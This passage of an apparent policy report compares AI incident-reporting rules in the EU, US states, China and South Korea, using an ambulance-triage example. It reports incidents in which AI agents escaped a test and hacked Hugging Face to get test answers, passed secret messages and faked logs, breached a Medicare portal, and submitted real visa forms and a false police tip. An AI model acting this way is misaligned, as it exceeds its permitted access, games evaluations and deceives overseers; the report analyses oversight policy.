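Article 73 applies only in part when some other reporting laws also apply. If the ambulance software legally counts as a medical device, the provider reports deaths and injuries under the medical device rules and uses Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law.

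The draft guidance applies this second exception to whole sectors, including water, gas and electricity, because operators there already report under the NIS2 directive and a similar law on the resilience of critical services. Under NIS2, an operator sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. This is faster than Article 73 requires, but the duty usually falls on the power company that uses the AI. The company that built the AI may have no such duty, even though it is the one that knows which other power companies use the same version. Article 73 makes the exception depend on the provider's own duties, so the draft seems to apply the exception too broadly.

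The 2026 amendment also changed who receives some reports. If the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. For example, if a provider based in Ireland sold call-ranking software that failed in Spain, the AI Office would inform the Irish authority, but the amendment does not expressly require it to inform the Spanish one.

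### From the ambulance centre to the model's developer

Suppose the ranking software uses a large model from another company. That company updates the model, which stops treating a "weight" on the chest as urgent, and the man dies. Once the postponed rules apply, the information would have to travel as follows:

1. **The centre tells the provider.** Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the centre takes on the provider's reporting duties.
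2. **The provider tells the authority and its customers.** Article 73 requires the report to the authority. Under Article 20, the provider must also correct a system that does not comply with the Act and inform the other centres that use it.
3. **The provider tells the model's developer.** The Act does not expressly require this. Article 25 requires a written agreement between them, but it is mainly about the information and technical help that the developer gives the provider.
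4. **The developer tells the AI Office.** It must do so only if its model is among the most capable and it learns that the model was involved. The Act does not expressly require it to warn every other company that uses the model.

The chain can break at the first step if the centre attributes the death to the heart attack and never examines the ranking. It can also break at the third if the provider only adds a rule to its own software, such as giving the highest class to every caller who mentions a weight on the chest. That would fix the ambulance software, but a hospital's triage tool built on the same model would still have the fault. If each of the first three steps worked 80% of the time, the developer would hear about only 51% of such faults. The Commission might spot the connection later from national authorities' reports, but only if those reports name the underlying model.

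A near miss, such as the rescue of the man with the heart attack, is not a serious incident but could still lead to a report under Article 26. When that article obliges the centre to stop using the software because of a risk to health or safety, the centre must also tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. The provider must then investigate and inform the authority too. There is no deadline in days, and reporting depends on the shift lead recognising that one bad ranking may be a sign of a wider risk.

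A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The amendment added the written-agreement rule to the list of provisions that carry this fine. Article 73 is not on that list, so each country sets its own penalty for a provider that fails to report. Where the AI Office supervises the provider, it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of any applicable provision, whether or not it is on the list.

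### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a reporting template and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The 2026 amendment did not delay this duty, according to the National Law Review.

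A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. A company that signs it agrees to send a first report within these periods after learning that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company's control
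- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that has not signed the code must still comply with Article 55 but can do so in another way.

Companies have already used this channel. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that this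 exemption covers an unreleased model even if it escapes from a test. But a model that breaks into another company's servers is arguably operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The request suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not fully answer these questions. Uuk also describes an open letter that urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own statements.

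### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

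- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
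- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can require a report before anyone is harmed. The death of the man with the heart attack would not fit any of the four, because the model did the task the centre gave it, but did it badly. In the EU, the model's developer might have to report the death within ten days.

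The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, a small sum for companies of that size. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that these companies must also publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone develop biological weapons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It covers large frontier developers, again defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

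Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is similar to the other two laws but adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could make reporting duties easier to enforce, since an auditor with access to a developer's internal records might find unreported incidents.

### What Washington has asked for

Merken and Scarcella found in September 2026 that no federal law generally required AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it under either rule. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require reports of behaviour such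 as a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

The White House acted in October without waiting for Congress. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert federal officials. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, which include channels for sharing information about control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

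In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building this system. The White House demands reports from companies and agencies are willing to receive them, but no federal statute defines a reportable AI incident or penalises companies for not reporting one. A developer that depends on government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway. The demand would do little for the ambulance centre, because its provider sells a product and probably does not develop advanced models.

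### China and South Korea

China has much shorter deadlines under its general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report an incident above a set level of severity, and most other network operators have four. The definition of an incident includes harm from software defects as well as attacks, so a failed AI system could qualify. But the thresholds depend on things like the length of an outage, the number of people affected and the financial loss, so a model's error in ranking one caller would fall far below them.

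South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, deals with AI directly but is less strict about reporting. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and must submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry. The act has no general deadline for reporting an individual incident. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

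### The deadlines side by side

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office in some cases | Set by each country; €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance | Provider, then importer or distributor and authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
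| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days in the code | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
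| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State government | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials | None in statute |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Incident above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Regulators, and police for critical infrastructure | Set by other laws |

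Suppose a large developer discovers at nine on Monday, 4 January 2027, that one of its models has deceived the staff monitoring it and copied its own weights to an outside server. If the event meets every definition, the White House expects to be told at once, and New York by nine on Thursday. The EU's code gives the developer until Saturday, and California gives it until 19 January. The developer could meet all four deadlines by sending everyone a short first report on Monday.

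These deadlines generally start when someone discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, which can be long after it happened. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Hoefer reports that the company did not detect this until late September. Even a one-hour deadline would not have required the company to tell the police before then. A company that monitors its models poorly can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened, so regulators should ask for the date of the incident as well as the date of its discovery.

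## Which faults should count as material?

Deadlines do nothing for a fault that nobody has to report. Suppose an update makes the ambulance centre's software rank calls from speakers of one minority language too low. This continues for a week, but the call-takers catch every error and nobody comes to harm. People could reasonably disagree about whether anyone outside the centre needs to know. Existing and proposed rules use four different triggers for a report:

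- Harm: someone has died or suffered an injury or a serious loss. This is the easiest trigger to apply, but the report comes too late for at least one person.
- A dangerous defect: the fault has hurt nobody but could do so if it recurred. American rules for nuclear parts and medical devices work this way. Someone has to judge the danger, and it is usually the company that would pay for the repair.
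- A breach of limits: the system did something its operator had not allowed, whatever the result.
- A near miss: someone has to decide how near is near enough.

### Control incidents and control near-misses

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 defines a breach of limits in detail. Under it, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the agent's task or keeping it under human oversight. These can be implicit. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It need not involve hacking, and the agencies' other examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

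An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If someone hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies if someone has secretly tampered with the model in advance. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates with the AI system, so an agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative causes both.

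The exclusion is useful for sorting incidents by cause, because a company needs different remedies for an agent that obeyed an attacker and one that overreached on its own. It would work less well as a condition for reporting, because the operator may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. A law that copied the definition would need a default, such as treating the event as a control incident until someone finds evidence of an attacker.

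A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, engineers might discover that agents in a closed test had internet access by mistake, although none had used it. The definition is based on how close the operator came to losing control, which can be quite different from how close anyone came to harm. The call-taker's rescue of the man with the heart attack was a near miss in the ordinary sense but not a control near-miss, because the software was never about to do anything except rank calls.

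### A week of wrong rankings

At 60 calls an hour, the ambulance centre takes 10,080 calls a week. If 5% of callers speak the minority language and the software ranks one in ten of their calls too low, it makes about 50 of these errors a week.

The harm trigger does not apply, because the call-takers corrected all 50. Nor does the breach-of-limits trigger, because the software did the job the centre gave it and merely did it badly. The fault does meet the other two. It was a dangerous defect from the moment the provider installed the update, and any of the 50 calls that involved a serious emergency was a near miss. The main rules would therefore treat it very differently:

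| Rule | Report required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not | No death or serious harm, and probably too few callers for a large-scale breach of rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 26, once it applies | Yes, from the centre | Staff have reason to think the software endangers callers |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | No injury, and no model deceiving its developer |
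| US agencies' guidance on control incidents | No | The software stayed within its task, and the guidance is voluntary |
| US medical device rule, if it covered the software | Yes, from the provider | A recurrence could kill someone |
| US nuclear defect rule, if it covered the software | Yes, from the provider | The defect could create a major hazard |

Only one of the AI rules would clearly require a report, and it depends on staff recognising a pattern, which could take a while. Call-takers normally move up 2% of all calls, or about 29 corrections a day. The fault adds about seven, not much more than the normal daily variation of five. If the centre recorded callers' languages, the pattern would be obvious, because the group would have about 60 corrections that week instead of ten.

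The week showed the safeguards working, but it is weak evidence that they will keep working. Although staff caught all 50 errors, the true rate at which they miss such errors could be almost 6% (at the 95% confidence level), which would let through about three a week. A real centre would not know that its record was perfect, because its count would leave out any error that nobody noticed.

### Hugging Face

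OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to get the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part. The agents exceeded their limits and affected an outside company, so the event fits the agencies' later definition of a control incident.

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a critical safety incident under the state's definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why this is plausible in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of incident, and only the one about a model deceiving its developer can apply without actual harm. The deception must also happen outside a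 test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena thought the test condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk seemed hardest to show, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

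An outside investigation published in late August, after Snow had spoken, found that the agents had left one another secret messages. Mission Local also reports that they faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue, though a lawyer could still dispute the catastrophic risk. They also show a weakness in the trigger, since a company may need a long investigation to find out whether it had to report an event within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require companies to have it before they report.

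OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The EU defines a serious incident by a list of harms, and the hack arguably caused none of them. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can count as serious incidents, but its guidance isn't binding.

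### The Medicare portal and the visa applications

Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

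This was again a breach of limits with no obvious injury. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the AI break-ins so far has clearly met the threshold in the US state laws. Yet the Australian government needed to know about the breach even if no one had been hurt, because it could have used the information at once, for example to check what the agent had reached and whether anyone else had got in the same way.

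The third case was milder. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote an official who said the department had processed none of them and nobody had compromised its systems.

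Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident, and the agencies' definition mostly supports that. The model had instructions to practise but acted on a live government service. It is less clear that the incident was "significant", since anyone can open the form and the applications had no result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact and being much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. The US agencies tell companies to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work. Until they publish a scale, one company could report an event that another would only record internally.

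The White House took the case more seriously than the damage alone would suggest. Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications along with other incidents, including a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The president's AI task force described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told all AI companies that notification was "not optional". The statement gave no threshold for notification, so it is hard to tell whether a single stray application would have required it.

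A rule triggered by bodily injury would have missed all four cases. A rule triggered by a breach of limits would have caught the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, and probably the visa applications, but missed the ambulance fault, which was the most likely of the four to kill someone. Lawmakers who want to cover both kinds of problem therefore need at least two triggers, one for systems that go beyond their task and another for systems that perform it dangerously badly.

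### The case for a wide threshold

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. Kara points out that people learned about the recent break-ins from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses.

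Internal use matters because AI companies are usually the first to use their most capable models. Arnold and Llerena add that companies may run these models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, especially when testing for dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face agents included one built on an unreleased model. A rule that applied only once a product was on sale would not have covered that agent.

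Arnold and Llerena would choose reportable events by how much the government could learn from them about risk. These might include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safety measures. The theft of a model or a loss of control should be reportable even without harm. This aim is sensible but hard to turn into a legal test, because a company may not know what would surprise a regulator. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to have the power to adjust the list as some kinds of event become well understood.

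Near misses can also provide information that accidents do not. Hoefer argues that collecting them could show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. In the ambulance example, the 50 corrections would show the software's blind spot and that call-takers were stopping the errors, whereas a report on one death would show only that they had failed to stop one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise counts near misses as incidents, though it found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

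These proposals mostly concern the developers of large models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes that a wider range of organisations should also report. New York's law selects developers by how much money and computing power they use for training, but a model that is cheaper to train can still do damage if it has enough freedom and the right tools. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang would therefore base the reporting threshold on a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and collect reports from everyone along the supply chain.

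Of the broad proposals, theirs comes closest to covering the ambulance software, which has little autonomy and no tools but works in a setting where a mistake can kill. GovAI's near-miss rule would cover the ambulance fault only if it extended to companies that build products on frontier models.

### The case for a narrow threshold

A spokesperson for California's emergency services office defended the narrower scope of the state's law, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement doesn't explain why the scope should be narrower, but legislators gave a reason when they drafted the bill. The California Assembly (2025) committee that examined it added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators raised the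 threshold to $500 million and excluded models trained with less computing power to address opponents' concerns.

These limits applied to developers, but the worry is at least as relevant to a small deployer. If a rule treated every corrected ranking as a near miss, the ambulance centre would have to report about 29 a day, even on days when nothing was wrong. At half an hour each, the reports would take more than 14 hours a day. A manager could save most of that time by discouraging call-takers from recording corrections, which would make callers less safe.

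The regulator could also have too much to read. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. If there were 30,000 and a regulator spent half an hour on each, eight or nine people could get through them in a year. If each needed two days of investigation, the regulator would need about 270 people. It could therefore feasibly read every report, but not investigate every incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, emphasizes getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Thousands of trivial reports could make that harder, because the few that need an answer the same day would be hard to find.

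OpenAI wants a wider law than California has now, but with a fairly narrow trigger. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face hack and might include the Medicare breach, depending on whether the portal held anything confidential. It would exclude the visa applications, because the form was public, and the ambulance fault. OpenAI's definition would give companies more certainty than "significant uninstructed actions", but it is modelled closely on one kind of accident, and the next serious one may be different.

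Reports can also expose weaknesses. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid revealing vulnerabilities, and it gave less detail than it otherwise would have. The risk of exposing weaknesses is a good reason to keep some reports confidential, at least until the problem is fixed, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can store them securely. Anthropic still briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

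### Would two tiers satisfy both sides?

Those who want a narrow definition mostly object to writing, reading or publishing a detailed report on every event. A two-tier rule would require fast notice of grave events and a periodic summary of the rest. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar. They would let companies combine and anonymise reports, and send a brief notice first and the details later if an urgent report would get in the way of repairs. Because such reports take little work, they argue, a law can require them for a wider range of events and keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

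The general idea predates this year's incidents. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on other incident-reporting systems to argue for a hybrid one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine safety-critical industries and discussed the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list how to sort incident information among the choices the state has to make early. The Governor of California has since published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, so legislators may soon have to decide what goes in each tier.

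Dividing the tiers by how much harm an event has caused would leave the ambulance fault unreported for too long. Nobody came to harm, so it would go into the next quarterly summary. If the fault began in early January, the regulator might not read about it until April. By then, twenty centres running the same update would have had about 13,000 wrong rankings. If their staff missed only 2% of these, 260 callers would have stayed in the wrong place in the queue.

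A better test is whether someone outside the organisation could prevent harm by acting now. Under that test, an organisation would send a notice within a day in any of these cases:

- The system may have contributed to a death or serious injury.
- The system has acted on outside people or computers without permission, and they may not know.
- The system has a defect that could kill or seriously injure someone, and other organisations may be using the same version.

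The notice could be a few lines long. For the language fault, the centre would give the software version, the language and advice to check those callers by hand. The quarterly summary would cover everything else, including breaches that stayed inside a test, near misses and routine corrections. It would need totals as well as counts, because readers can't judge 60 corrections without knowing that they came from 504 calls and that ten would be normal.

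Reporting every correction separately would take the centre more than 5,000 hours a year, while four summaries at a day each would take about 32 hours, plus half an hour for each urgent notice. If 5,000 centres each sent four summaries a year and each summary took half an hour to read, the regulator would need about six people to read them. A small centre could save more time by having the provider compile the summary from the software's logs, though someone at the centre should check it, since the provider has an interest in how it looks.

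This threshold would mostly classify the three cases from 2026 correctly. The Medicare breach would have required a notice within a day of discovery instead of a month. The visa applications would also have required a notice, because the State Department was better placed than anyone to find and discard them. An email with the dates and reference numbers would have been enough, and the analysis of why the model did this could have waited for the summary.

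The Hugging Face incident is more debatable. Arnold and Llerena list it among the events for which a more relaxed timetable may be acceptable. That seems right for the full report, which outside investigators did not finish until late August, but not for the notice, because a company under attack needs to know who is attacking it and whether the attack has stopped. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI did not announce that its own models were responsible until five days later.

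Two disagreements would remain. One is over who decides which tier an event belongs in. The company knows most about the event, but Boeing's reviews of its missing cockpit alert showed that a company can sincerely conclude that a dangerous fault is harmless. The rule could require a notice whenever the company was still unsure after a few days, and regulators could check a sample of the events left for the summary. Companies would then send some unnecessary notices. At half an hour each, these would be a small burden unless companies sent so many that regulators stopped reading them promptly.

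The other disagreement is over who has to report, and splitting reports into tiers does not settle it. A rule limited to the largest developers would spare small companies, but the ambulance software's provider would probably not have to file either a notice or a summary. A rule based on use would cover the provider and the centre but exempt a start-up whose software recommends films. That fits Matias and Zhang's concern with where people use a system, and it partly addresses the California committee's worry about small companies. But some of those companies sell to ambulance centres, and they would have to report however little money they make.

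## Does a duty to report produce honest and useful reports?

A law could require both the ambulance centre and its provider to report dangerous faults and still produce few useful reports. A fault may go unnoticed, or staff may notice it and tell no one. The provider may report late or leave out the worst part, and the regulator may do nothing with the reports it receives.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

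On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. It entered a made-up sighting of someone matching a description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

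The tip went to spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and homicide detectives never saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A 72-hour deadline from discovery, like New York's, would have brought the notice forward by only six days. The police could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, because the tip appeared to come from a person. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace actions to particular AI agents. These might have let the police contact Anthropic in July.

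### Deadlines that start with awareness

Suppose two AI companies each have 100 reportable incidents a year. One reviews its models' activity every day and finds 80 incidents. The other waits for complaints and finds 10. Both report everything they find within three days, so both have a perfect compliance record, but the careless company appears to have an eighth as many incidents. It also spends less on monitoring and answers fewer questions from regulators and journalists.

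Finding incidents can mean searching a very large number of records. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading that many transcripts at a minute each would take about eight million hours, so a company has to automate most of the search, and it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to search for.

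A duty to monitor would let a regulator act before the company knows of an incident. The company would have to keep logs, review them within a set time and name the person responsible. Members of Congress have had to ask for such details afterwards. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected its test environments' network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. They also asked whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and complained that the company's answer to their August letter had not addressed this.

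A reporting deadline could also start when a company with adequate monitoring *should* have known about an incident. Lawyers would argue over "adequate", so a fixed maximum interval between checks might work better for actions that leave a clear trace. If Anthropic had been required to review every form within a week of a test agent submitting it, the company would have found the false tip by 25 July.

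The ambulance software's wrong rankings leave no such trace, so an auditor could plant errors among recorded calls and measure how many the centre and provider find, and how quickly. A company that stored its logs but never read them would fail this test. Monitoring also exposes private conversations, including callers' medical emergencies, to more people or programs, so the duty would need to limit who can see the records and how long the company may keep them.

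### When staff do not pass it on

Health workers often notice faulty devices without reporting them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of several thousand health workers. About 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, so both averages are imprecise. They probably understate the underreporting, because someone who has reported one event may not have reported others.

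Some staff do not know where to report. In a study at a single academic hospital, *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, more than 66% of intensive-care nurses said they had experienced technical or user errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system. That country's regulator received 410 reports in 2012 and 68 the next year, a drop that is hard to explain by safer equipment alone.

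Manufacturers submit over 95% of the reports in the main US device database, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). The regulator therefore learns about problems mainly from companies with a commercial interest in the device, and those companies depend on nurses and doctors to report the problems to them.

The ambulance centre could add a button, next to the software's ranking, that saves the call and alerts both the shift lead and the provider. A call-taker could press it in a second without needing to know who the regulator is. But call-takers may stop pressing it if they never hear what happened to their reports, or if a manager uses the reports to count how often they disagree with the software.

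### How late are device reports?

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured how often manufacturers met the 30-day US reporting deadline. The study examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compared when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with when the FDA received the report.

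| Time to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counted over 1.2 million reports as missing the deadline. That figure includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late. Among reports with usable dates, 84% met the deadline.

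The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Two-thirds of them arrived after more than 180 days, which looks more like neglect or a backlog than slow paperwork. Lateness was also more common for higher-risk devices, at 22.4% for the highest-risk class and 6.9% for the lowest.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The regulator could therefore have prevented more than half of the late reports by getting three companies to report on time. An AI regulator should look at each company's record as well as the average, because an average of 84% could come from every company being a little careless or from a few being very late.

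These figures may understate late reporting, because manufacturers supplied the dates themselves. A company that took six months to recognise a complaint as a reportable event might enter the date it did so and appear to have reported on time. The study also could not establish why reports were late or whether the delays harmed anyone.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. It braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further.

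Cruise (2024) later released a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate its dealings with regulators. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew of the dragging by the morning after the crash, including some who then briefed officials. The employees giving the briefings planned to play a video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". In the meeting with NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, technical problems stopped the part showing the dragging from playing, and nobody described it.

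That afternoon Cruise filed its written crash report. NHTSA's order required an account of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A second report, due ten days after the crash, left it out too. The software engineer Dan Luu writes in notes on the law firm's findings that a paralegal checked for updates before filing the second report, but nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging.

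Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report, and NHTSA discovered the omission by watching it. City transport, police and fire officials also saw the video that afternoon, this time without technical problems, and asked about the dragging. The plan to show the video without explaining it could therefore work, but only if the video played properly and viewers understood what they were seeing.

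In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it was shown had ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, which CalMatters (2023) identified as NHTSA. Cruise's staff recalled playing the full video, and a forensic review could not establish which version the department had seen.

The department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on 24 October, both because it judged the cars unsafe and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Other penalties followed:

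- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer supervision. Cruise had to report observed traffic violations, as well as the mileage and fleet size that the crash-reporting order leaves out.
- The state's utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had originally offered $75,000, a figure the California Public Utilities Commission asked it to justify.
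- Cruise agreed with federal prosecutors to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving NHTSA a false record. The prosecutors can revive the case if it breaks the three-year agreement.

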